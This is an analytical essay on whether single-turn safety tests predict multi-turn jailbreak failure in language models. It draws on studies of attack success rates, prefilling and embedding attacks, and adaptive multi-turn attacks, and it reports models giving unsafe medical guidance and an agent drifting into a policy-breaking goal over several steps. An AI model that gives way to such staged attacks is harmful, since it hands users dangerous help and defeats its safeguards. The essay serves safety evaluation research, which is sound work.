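# Single-turn tests as predictors of multi-turn safety failure in language models

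## What a single-turn test would have to predict

Testers usually assess a large language model's safety by sending it prompts that invite harm, such as requests for help with a fraud or for a drug regimen that no doctor has prescribed. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each response is a failure. When the prompts are attempts to get around the model's safeguards, testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge scores as having obtained the harmful result. A turn is one message to the model together with the model's response, and a single-turn test scores one response to one prompt.

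Real use often runs longer than one turn. A conversation can go on for dozens of turns, and an agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands or calling tools, then reading the results) may take many actions before it finishes. The whole sequence is called a trajectory. A multi-turn test runs a conversation or agent task over several turns and scores the outcome. Its result can differ from a single-turn test's because every step can look acceptable even when the trajectory ends in harm. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that creates an empty script at a computer's command line and changes the script's permissions. Both steps are routine, but they contribute to the harm if the agent later writes harmful code into the script.

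An undated practitioner's memo, *Why Single-Turn Safety Benchmarks Systematically Underestimate Agentic Risk*, describes a case from its author's own work. A prototype agent passed single-turn tests almost perfectly. Inside a planning loop, where it saw only part of the situation, it began with two harmless clarifications, and by the fourth step it had accepted a reworded goal that broke the policy. A classifier that reads messages one at a time would not have flagged any of them. The memo covers one unnamed prototype and gives no counts, so it is evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often. The worry is common enough that Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes advice to test over several turns.

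The obstacle to multi-turn testing is cost. The memo puts its price per sample at five to ten times that of single-turn testing, with a ten-turn test at ten times. These multiples roughly match the number of calls to the model. The amount of text grows faster, because each call includes everything that came before. If messages and responses are all the same length, the model reads a hundred messages' worth of text over ten turns, against one in a single-turn test, though caching repeated text reduces the cost. This expense is the reason to ask whether trajectory-level signals can be distilled into single-turn proxies, which the memo leaves open. A proxy is a cheap measurement used in place of an expensive one because someone thinks it predicts the expensive one's result. That result is the target outcome, which here is failure somewhere in a trajectory.

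The memo also gives three arguments for single-turn tests, despite criticising them. On a fixed budget, a broad sweep of single prompts may find more problems than a few long conversations. Results are also easier to reproduce, since a small difference in an early turn can greatly change how a long conversation ends. The memo's word "deterministic" is too strong, though, because a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. The last argument is that single-turn tests set a baseline, because a model that fails them will certainly fail multi-turn tests. This is true by definition if the multi-turn test opens with the same prompt, the model gives the same response, and any failed turn counts as a failure. With other openings, it is an empirical claim for which the memo has no data.

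### Order, level, cases and changes

Whether a single-turn test works as a proxy depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A hospital choosing among eight models needs to rank them from safest to least safe. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it fails, because failure in 2% of conversations and failure in 40% call for different decisions, even if the model is the best on the market. Engineers fixing failures need to know which test cases fail. After safety training (further training to make a model handle harmful requests better), the developer needs to know whether it made the model safer.

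One experiment shows how much single-turn and multi-turn results can differ. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) had a language model draft three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious condition announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication guidance, and then sends two follow-ups that pursue the same plan. They reviewed the drafts with physicians, had some revised or regenerated, dropped others and kept 500. They then tested eight models on all 500 conversations, with the user's messages fixed in advance. A language-model judge labelled every response safe, leaky or unsafe, where "leaky" means a partial disclosure that stops short of usable guidance. Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations and then settled their disagreements; the judge matched their final labels 94.3% of the time.

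First-turn results ranked the models fairly well. Models that gave more unsafe first responses also tended to be the ones that gave way later, with some exceptions. But first-turn results badly underestimated the overall failure rate, since 26.4% of conversations were unsafe at the first turn and 71.6% contained an unsafe response somewhere. They were also poor at identifying which conversations would fail. Of the 2,864 conversations that failed, only 1,054 had failed at the first turn, so a tester who read only first responses would have missed 63% of the failures. The experiment provides no evidence on whether first-turn results can track changes in a model's multi-turn safety, because Jamil and Schmitt compared eight different models rather than one model before and after training.

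A proxy that predicted every case correctly in every version of every model would also get the order, the level and the changes right. A much less accurate proxy might get some of these right and others wrong. For example, it could get the average level right by overestimating half the models and underestimating the other half, which would put the models in the wrong order.

### The arithmetic of turns

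The link between one turn and many has an exact form. Call $h_t$ the hazard at turn $t$: the probability that the model fails at that turn, given that it has not failed before. A trajectory stays safe through turn $T$ only if it gets past each turn up to then, so

$$P(\text{failure by turn } T) = 1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T).$$

With a constant hazard of 3%, the chance of failing within ten turns is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Over fifty turns, which is not long for an agent, it rises to 78%. Multiplying the per-turn survival chances doesn't assume that turns are independent, because each hazard is conditional on what came before. Assumptions are needed only to estimate the later hazards when just $h_1$ has been measured.

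The formula comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. Several groups have applied it to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses a product of this kind to estimate the share of dialogues still safe after each of ten turns. It counts a dialogue as failed at the first turn whose safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) makes the hazard conditional on the conversation so far, but it studies wrong answers under hostile follow-up questions, so only its method is relevant to safety.

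The counts in Jamil and Schmitt are detailed enough to calculate the hazard at each turn. At turn one, 26.4% of conversations failed. Among those that opened with a safe response, 53.7% failed at turn two, and of the 1,350 that remained, 224 (16.6%) failed at turn three. Combining these rates gives the observed total of 71.6%. The calculation omits 31 conversations that opened with a leaky response, which are too few to matter. A tester who had only the first-turn score and assumed a constant hazard would have forecast 60%. That forecast would have been further off if its errors hadn't partly cancelled, since the second hazard was twice the first and the third was well below the first.

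Assuming a constant hazard can also overestimate failure, and by a much larger margin. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trajectories of a delayed-gratification game. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes a small reward, which ends the episode, or waits for a larger one. This isn't a safety task, but taking the small reward is a failure that happens at a definite step. The initial failure rate was 6.2%, and the total was 17.6%. A constant hazard of 6.2% over 20 steps would have produced a total of 72%.

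Sorting probably explains part of that gap. Bogdanov and colleagues pooled eight model families and 64 experimental conditions. The combinations of model and condition most likely to take the reward drop out early, so the later steps contain mostly those less likely to take it. Sorting can also happen within a single model. Suppose a model fails 3% of the prompts in a test. If every prompt carries a 3% risk each time, the total reaches 26% after ten turns. If 3% of the prompts always produce a failure and the rest never do, the total after ten turns is still 3%. A single-turn test run once gives the same score in both cases. Repeating each prompt several times would distinguish them and take little compute.

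Sampling error makes the prediction more uncertain. If a test finds three failures in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. Under a constant hazard, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is then between about 6% and 59%. A test for rare first-turn failures therefore needs many prompts before its result can be used to predict failure over many turns.

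### Where the first turn loses its hold on the rest

A first-turn score determines the total failure rate only if the hazards at later turns follow from the first by a known rule. The hazard need not stay constant. If it doubled at turn two in every model, a tester who knew that could correct for it. But no single correction works if the rule differs between models or between versions of one model. In Jamil and Schmitt it clearly does differ: among conversations with a safe first turn, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

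History is one reason. At turn five a model responds to a text that contains its own four earlier responses, and an early concession may make the next one more likely. Luo and colleagues write this down formally. The agent draws each action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on the context $c_{t-1}$, and the context then grows to take in the action and the observation that followed it:

$$a_t \sim P_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid c_{t-1}), \qquad c_t = (c_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

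An ordinary single-turn test samples how the agent behaves at $c_0$, the bare instruction, which is a separate fact from how it behaves at $c_5$.

The user may also adapt. A fixed list of prompts can't include a reply to a refusal that the model has not yet given, whereas a person or an automated attacker reads the refusal and tries something else. The later hazards then depend on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. For this reason Cisco, the network-equipment company, concluded from tests of 15 commercial models that single-turn ASR is not a reliable proxy once an attacker can adapt across turns. The total failure rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a stronger attacker would raise it for the same model with the same first-turn score.

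The hardest case for a proxy is harm that exists only in the combination of turns, as with the empty script. A judge who reads each action alone finds nothing wrong, so every measured hazard is zero and the formula returns zero for a trajectory that ended in harm. The formula works only if the judge scores each turn in light of everything before it. A single-turn test could still predict such failures indirectly if models that do badly on single prompts also tend to assemble harm piece by piece. Someone would have to demonstrate that correlation, since no mechanism guarantees it.

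In practice, these causes occur together. The user's messages in Jamil and Schmitt never adapt to the model's replies, which rules out adaptation as a cause. But the follow-ups are worded more mildly than the opening request, and the judge labels dosage advice unsafe partly because the user declared a plan to self-treat two messages earlier. The jump at turn two could come from the model's own history, the milder wording or the combination, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

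Other designs can separate the causes better. A matched test pursues the same harmful goal with the same model, once in a single turn and once over several. A recorded-prefix test gives the model an existing conversation up to some point and scores only its next response, which holds the history fixed and needs only one model call. A third design replays only the most recent attacker messages from a successful attack in a new conversation. The attack's effective horizon is the smallest number of these messages that reproduces the original result. If the horizon is one, the last message was enough without the earlier conversation.

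### Measuring agreement on order

Studies that compare a cheap test with an expensive one mostly report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two tests put the same models in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's. Rank the models on each test, take the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models without ties. Here are four invented models with a single-turn failure rate and two possible sets of ten-turn results.

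| Model | Single-turn failures | Ten-turn failures, set X | Ten-turn failures, set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 4% | 45% | 21% |
| C | 6% | 40% | 22% |
| D | 8% | 70% | 90% |

In set X, B and C swap ranks, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1-12/60 = 0.8$. Spearman's coefficient is designed to compare ranks and ignore the level of risk, so $\rho = 1$ in set Y, where the order is unchanged, even though single-turn rates of 2, 4, 6 and 8% gave no indication that A, B and C would end up almost level and D far worse.

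A high correlation is also weaker evidence when it comes from only a few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a rank correlation of 0.8 or better, so chance alone would reach 0.8 one time in six. Jamil and Schmitt tested eight models and found a correlation of 0.81 between the first-turn unsafe rate and the rate of later collapse, a value that chance would seldom produce. Even so, four of the 28 possible pairs of models reversed their order. The correlation is less reassuring for a buyer comparing two models with similar single-turn results than for one comparing the best with the worst.

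The 0.81 correlation between the first-turn failure rate and the collapse rate is more informative than it might look, because the collapse rate counts only conversations that opened safely. A correlation between the first-turn rate and failure at any turn would be partly automatic, since the any-turn total includes the first-turn failures.

### What medicine requires of a substitute

None of this establishes whether a change made a model safer. Medicine has an older and stricter standard for that kind of question. Drug trials often can't wait for deaths, so researchers measure a quicker substitute, such as tumour size or blood pressure, called a surrogate endpoint. Correlation with the true outcome is not enough to justify using a surrogate. For example, hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial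 found that the therapy increased cardiac events.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a definition that would exclude such cases. A response variable is a surrogate only if a test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the true endpoint". To make this checkable he wrote it in terms of hazards. Let $\lambda_T$ be the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time $t$, let $x$ be the treatment, and let $S(t)$ be the surrogate's history up to then. The main condition is

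$$\lambda_T\{t; S(t), x\} = \lambda_T\{t; S(t)\}.$$

Once the surrogate's history is known, learning which treatment the patient received must not improve the forecast of the outcome, so the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. Prentice also requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, and he excludes treatments whose effects on the surrogate happen to cancel exactly in average risk.

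One of his examples closely resembles a first-turn score. He notes that researchers can use deaths in the first two years of a trial as a surrogate for all deaths if they assume only that death rates after those two years do not depend on the treatment. If the treatment is safety training, the equivalent assumption is that training does not change the hazards at later turns. Suppose a model has a hazard of 5% at turn one and 3% at each of the next nine turns. It fails in 27.8% of ten-turn conversations. If training cuts only the first hazard, to 1%, the total drops to 24.7%. The single-turn test correctly shows an improvement, but a fivefold reduction in its failure rate lowers the total by only about three percentage points. If the same training also raised the later hazards from 3% to 4%, the single-turn score would still be 1%, but the total would be 31.4%, higher than before training.

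Under Prentice's definition, whether a measure is a valid surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. He writes that blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for cholesterol drugs, which work differently. The same caution seems right for language models. A single-turn refusal score might fairly compare two versions of the same refusal training. It would be useless for judging a monitor that reads the whole conversation and intervenes at turn six, because such a monitor lowers the hazard at later turns without changing the first.

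Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would qualify. He cited a large heart-disease trial in which the intervention changed blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a later checklist for trial protocols, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Statisticians have since moved to graded measures. In *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues report validation separately at the individual-patient and trial levels. This distinction is close to the one between predicting which test cases fail and predicting whether a change helped.

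So the strict criterion is best read as a description of what could go wrong. It is also partly testable, because data that contain both the surrogate and the true endpoint can reveal a violation. Prentice thought, however, that a case for the criterion would normally need an argument about mechanism too. For a language model, the data would be full conversations with the versions before and after the change. A developer who wants to rely on the single-turn test therefore has to collect these conversations at least once for each kind of change.

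## Plain harmful prompts as a predictor of expensive attack searches

The best evidence for a single-turn proxy comes from *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, a study that included no long conversations. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's response to a plain harmful request predicts how well it withstands hundreds of attempts to get the same request past its safeguards.

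The team wanted to predict the combined result of six published attack methods, ranging from collections of hand-written prompts to automated searches. Together the methods supplied 727 candidate prompts for each harmful request, and an attack counted as a success if any one of them worked. A prompt worked only if two classifiers both flagged the model's response as harmful. The team ran this suite on 33 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 300 harmful requests, for a total of more than 7 million attempts. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, the suite took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, or about six days per model for all 300.

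Beyer and colleagues compared three proxies. The simplest sends the request unchanged and scores one response. The second, prefilling, supplies the first words of a response that complies and lets the model continue. The third perturbs the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text before processing it. This requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. The first two took about one second per request, and the third took about five.

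### Good order, poor level

Across six model families, plain requests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full suite, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two proxies reached 0.79 and 0.90. (Beyer and colleagues give 0.97 in the abstract of their workshop version.) They also report Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.83 for plain requests, which means that plain requests and the full suite agreed on about 11 pairs in 12 if there were no ties.

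The plain request was much worse at predicting the level of risk. Its own ASR was mostly below 5%, except for models that the suite broke almost every time. From a score of 2%, a developer could therefore infer little about whether the suite would succeed on a third of the requests or on most of them. The embedding attack gave a better linear fit, with a correlation of 0.87, so a developer who wants to estimate the suite's ASR has a reason to spend the extra seconds running it.

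Plain requests also ranked versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, at least as well as the other proxies did. The linear correlation was only 0.62 because several versions scored close to zero.

The team also tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They trained Llama 3 8B for between 1 and 300 steps with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. Plain-request ASR and suite ASR generally moved together. According to the paper's text, plain requests ranked the checkpoints significantly better than the other proxies did, but according to a figure caption, all three were similar. Results were similar for a second training method, with only four checkpoints. This is some evidence that a single-turn test can track changes in a model, which would help a developer choose which checkpoints to run through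 the full suite. But each set of checkpoints comes from a single training run, in which more training generally improved both measures. The experiment didn't test a case where training reduced failures on plain requests but left the model just as easy to attack.

The choice of models probably raised the correlation too. The list includes seven that researchers had hardened against attacks and others with very weak safeguards, and models that differ this much are easier to rank. Many of the models are also closely related (six of the 24 named ones are versions of Mistral 7B), so the 33 models provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would.

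### The floor

A plain-request test can't rank models that all score zero. If a model's true failure rate on plain requests is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures on $n$ independently drawn prompts is $(1-p)^n$.

| True plain-request ASR | No failures in 50 prompts | No failures in 300 | No failures in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | almost never |
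| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 5% |

A model with a true ASR of 1% will therefore show no failures in about 60% of 50-prompt tests and about 5% of 300-prompt tests. This matches what Beyer and colleagues saw when they varied the number of prompts. The embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did when there were fewer than 50 prompts, because it succeeds often enough to give usable counts, but plain requests did better with 50 or more. They expect plain-request tests to need more prompts as models become more robust.

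A tester needs roughly $3/p$ prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where $p$ is the model's failure rate. Ranking models takes more prompts. If one model fails 1% of plain requests and another fails 2%, the expected counts on 300 prompts are three and six failures. Assuming the two models' failures are independent, the test will produce a tie or the wrong order about one time in five.

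The main obstacles to a larger test are writing thousands of distinct, clearly harmful requests and judging the responses accurately enough. Compute is a smaller obstacle, since 3,000 prompts at one second each would take 50 minutes, compared with six days for the suite. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the automated judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* against human labels on 600 responses to attacks. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, a model that fails 1% of plain requests would have a measured failure rate of about 3%, and three-quarters of its recorded failures would be false alarms. The judge may make fewer errors on plain requests, since a flat refusal is easy to recognise. But the false-alarm rate also varied by model, reaching 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a difference of that size could reverse the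 order of two safe models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue more generally that small datasets and unreliable judges can make fair comparisons impossible.

A score of zero should at least be reported with an upper bound. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a 95% upper bound of 3.6% for a result with no successes, which is the bound for 100 trials. For 300 trials, the bound would be 1.2%.

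Testing only one response per prompt adds more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. This makes results easier to repeat but can hide failures that appear when the model samples its words, as it usually does for real users. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared ten responses to each attack prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

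A tester can learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability of a harmful response instead of recording a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this probability for each test query, then tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. It uses 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs too rare for random sampling to find. Both methods they compared beat naive sampling, and the better one searches for inputs that produce the rare output. Their experiments used small models and formally specified inputs, so they differ considerably from a safety test of a commercial chatbot.

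The wording of a model's responses can also help predict its ASR. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) maps models by how similarly they respond to the same prompts, then predicts a new model's ASR from the known ASRs of its neighbours. In principle this can separate two models that both refuse everything, since they may refuse in different ways. The predicted ASR was for 2,622 prompts, each the last message of a multi-turn attack sent on its own. With 50 prompts, the map combined with a simple failure count identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The count had 84% of the weight at that size, and the map was most useful with five prompts or fewer. Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which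 suggests that the map picks up a model's general manner of responding. The method requires similar models that have already been tested in full, and it still predicts only single-turn results.

### From one attempt to hundreds

It isn't obvious why a score of 1% or 2% on one attempt should predict the result of 727. Work on repeated sampling, where an attacker keeps trying until something works, helps to explain when it would. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own probability of success per attempt. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$,

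$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The speed at which risk grows depends on $\alpha$. The ASR on one attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which doesn't determine $\alpha$.

A model that fails less often on single attempts can still fail on more requests after repeated attempts, as two invented models show. The first has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=49$, so it fails 2% of single attempts, with the risk spread fairly widely across requests. The second has $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1.9$, so it fails 5% of single attempts, but a few requests account for most of the failures. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on 67% of requests with the first model and 34% with the second.

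Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data, but between attack methods rather than models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower ASR than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline. This requires a tenth as many attempts, but it still requires repeated attempts on every request, which a test with one response per prompt doesn't provide.

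The Beta assumption doesn't always hold. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while a long tail rarely or never did, and no single Beta curve could fit this pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success over repeated attempts follows no fixed power law, and that its 400-prompt set limited most of its fits. Forecasts far beyond the measured number of attempts therefore deserve caution.

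The 727 candidates in Beyer and colleagues' suite are different prompts, so the formula applies to them only by analogy. The high rank correlation they report suggests that risk generally grew faster under attack for models that failed more plain requests. This pattern comes from 33 models, and it doesn't follow mathematically that others will show it.

### Newer models and longer attacks

Beyer and colleagues worked mostly with models that were small even by 2024 standards, and they recommend checking the result on larger models and different attacks. They also used only one public set of requests, so a developer who trained a model to refuse those requests would lower its plain score without necessarily making it harder to attack.

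Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, provide a rough check on a larger set of models. They tested 39 open-weight models on 1,200 plain prompts and on attacked versions of the same prompts. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 20% to 40%. On a five-grade scale, four models kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. The one-grade drop shared by most models tends to preserve their order, but five models fell from Good to Poor. The unsafe rate on plain prompts was well above zero, so the choice of prompts can reduce the floor effect. However, the judge was much noisier, wrongly flagging about 30% of safe responses in a validation set made from attack prompts.

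Floor effects already limit what plain harmful prompts can predict about frontier models. Timm and colleagues tested seven commercial models in June and July 2026, and every model refused almost all of the 72 plain technical requests in chemistry and explosives. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through that many requests without a failure about half the time. Under attack, the models differed widely. The researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five risk domains. Of 500 jailbreaks that an expert assembled, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak counts cover all five domains and the refusal result covers only two, so the comparison isn't exact, but a near-zero failure rate on plain requests clearly left much about a model's resistance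 to jailbreaks undetermined.

A slightly stronger test that takes little compute may predict the results of expert attacks where plain requests don't. Timm and colleagues also assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from the same components. Across the ten combinations of five domains and the two vulnerable models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Two models are weak evidence for a general claim, and the shared components make some agreement likely. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds a related kind of test by using a few development models to select attack prompts for a fixed benchmark.

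General capability scores would require even less extra testing, since developers already measure capability, but they look like a poor substitute for plain harmful prompts. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed between ten minutes and seven hours to break a model. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found a stronger pattern across more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models: attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Because this predictor depends on the attacker as well as the target, it can't give a model a single safety score.

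The biggest limit on Beyer and colleagues' result is that their suite searches over prompts rather than building a conversation in which the model's earlier responses shape what comes next. It measures how far an attacker can raise the first-turn hazard by changing the prompt, but not the hazards at later turns. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused every direct request, but a multi-turn attack using simulated earlier turns fully succeeded on 72% of the harmful behaviours tested. The model still had the lowest average ASR of the four models ranked, so its perfect score on plain prompts greatly understated its risk but was consistent with its rank. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports ASRs from 42% to 100% for adaptive multi-turn attacks on ten models from eight vendors, so there is plenty of variation for a single-turn test to predict. In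 Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-turn and multi-turn results agreed much less closely than Beyer and colleagues' two tests did.

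## Cisco's paired tests of commercial and open-weight models

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn results for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Customers can use closed models only through an online service. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total). It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks against the models, in which an attacker adapts its messages to the model's replies.

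Cisco groups the multi-turn attacks into 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, with just under five attacks per conversation. Those numbers are close to the 96 harm categories and five attack strategies on Cisco's public leaderboard, so a "conversation" here is probably one harmful goal that the attacker pursued with each strategy in turn.

Cisco's researchers deliberately included single prompts that often succeed, whereas Beyer and colleagues' study used plain requests. The leaderboard lists 55 prompting procedures, only one of which is a direct question. Even the most resistant model failed about 44 of its 2,006 prompts, so the scores don't cluster at zero as they can with plain requests.

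| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
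| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a news report by SC Media. Cisco's leaderboard score is the average of a model's single-turn and multi-turn resistance, so the three approximate single-turn figures are calculated from that score and the multi-turn ASR. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* quotes the combined scores. It also quotes separate scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which match the May report, so the leaderboard seems to use the same data. The table omits Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their single-turn rates are between 2.19% and 3.64%, and their multi-turn rates are 13.53% and 13.36%.

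### Is single-turn ASR "not a proxy"?

Cisco's blog post summarising the study has a section headed "Single-Turn ASR Is Not a Proxy". Its main evidence is the difference between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates (ASR). The multi-turn rate ranges from 34.74 points below the single-turn rate (Nova Lite) to 55.25 points above it (Gemini 3 Pro), and the two rates differ by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models.

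Gaps like these make a model's single-turn score a poor estimate of its multi-turn risk, but single-turn scores might still rank the models correctly.

Cisco doesn't report a rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn failure rates, but one can be calculated from its figures. It is about 0.47 for the ten models with published pairs. For all 15 models it is only slightly higher, at about 0.5, even though the other five all have gaps of 15 points or less. This holds wherever Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fall within their range. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are the main reason the correlation isn't higher. Their gaps are only about three points, but they failed at least twice as many single prompts as GPT-5.2 or any Claude model, and their multi-turn failure rates are among the lowest.

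With 15 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because the models come from only five companies and several are closely related. About a third of the 105 possible pairs of models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The share was one in seven in Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations and about one in 12 in Beyer and colleagues' experiment.

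Nova 2 Lite accounts for 11 of the reversed pairs. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.7 for the full set and 0.68 for the models with published pairs. These figures show how much the result depends on one model, but they aren't better estimates, because dropping the worst-fitting model nearly always raises a correlation.

Some of the other disagreement is noise. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so an ASR near 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Six models have multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, and their order could easily change if Cisco repeated the test.

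The single-turn test looks more useful when it only sorts models into two groups. The nine models with single-turn rates below 10% all had multi-turn rates between 11% and 25%. Of the six models above 10%, five had multi-turn rates of at least 28%, and the exception was Nova 2 Lite. The 10% threshold is based on these same results, so it needs testing on new models. A buyer who used it to make a shortlist would have rejected all the worst models, along with one of the best. But the single-turn rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 differed by only about half a percentage point, so the buyer couldn't have told from them that GPT-5.4 would fail twice as often under multi-turn attack.

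In its discussion of the results, Cisco calls resistance to single prompts and resistance to longer attacks "related but not interchangeable", which describes the data better than the blog's heading does.

In an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang, one of the report's two authors, said that single-turn scores describe performance "in scenarios that attackers don't use". Even if that were true, the scores could still predict multi-turn failures, because a proxy doesn't have to resemble the outcome it predicts.

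### Converting one rate into the other

If the relationship between the two rates were stable, a buyer could convert a single-turn score into a multi-turn estimate. The constant-hazard formula suggests a way to do it. Let $S$ be the single-turn ASR and $M$ the multi-turn ASR, both as fractions. If a multi-turn attack amounted to $k$ independent attempts, each with probability $S$ of success, then $1-M=(1-S)^k$, and so

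$$k=\frac{\ln(1-M)}{\ln(1-S)}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, $k$ is $\ln(0.8884)/\ln(0.9781)$, or about 5. A multi-turn attack on that model was about as likely to succeed as at least one of five independent single prompts. The conversion would be usable only if $k$ were roughly the same for every model.

The values are about 10 for GPT-5.4, 2 for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, 1.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, and 0.2 for Nova 2 Lite. The highest is about fifty times the lowest, far more than sampling error could produce.

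Eight of the 15 models have a $k$ between about 4 and 7: the five Claude models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Setting $k$ at 5.5 for all eight would predict each multi-turn ASR to within seven percentage points, although the true rates range from 11% to 88%. The same setting would predict 90% for Nova 2 Lite, which had a true rate of 8%. The conversion therefore works well for about half the models, but a tester would have to run the multi-turn test to find out whether it works for a new one.

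### Eight open-weight models

Cisco's team had run a similar comparison on open-weight models six months earlier. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight models. For the multi-turn test, they wrote 96 harmful goals and pursued them with five strategies in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the attacker's messages and also scored the responses.

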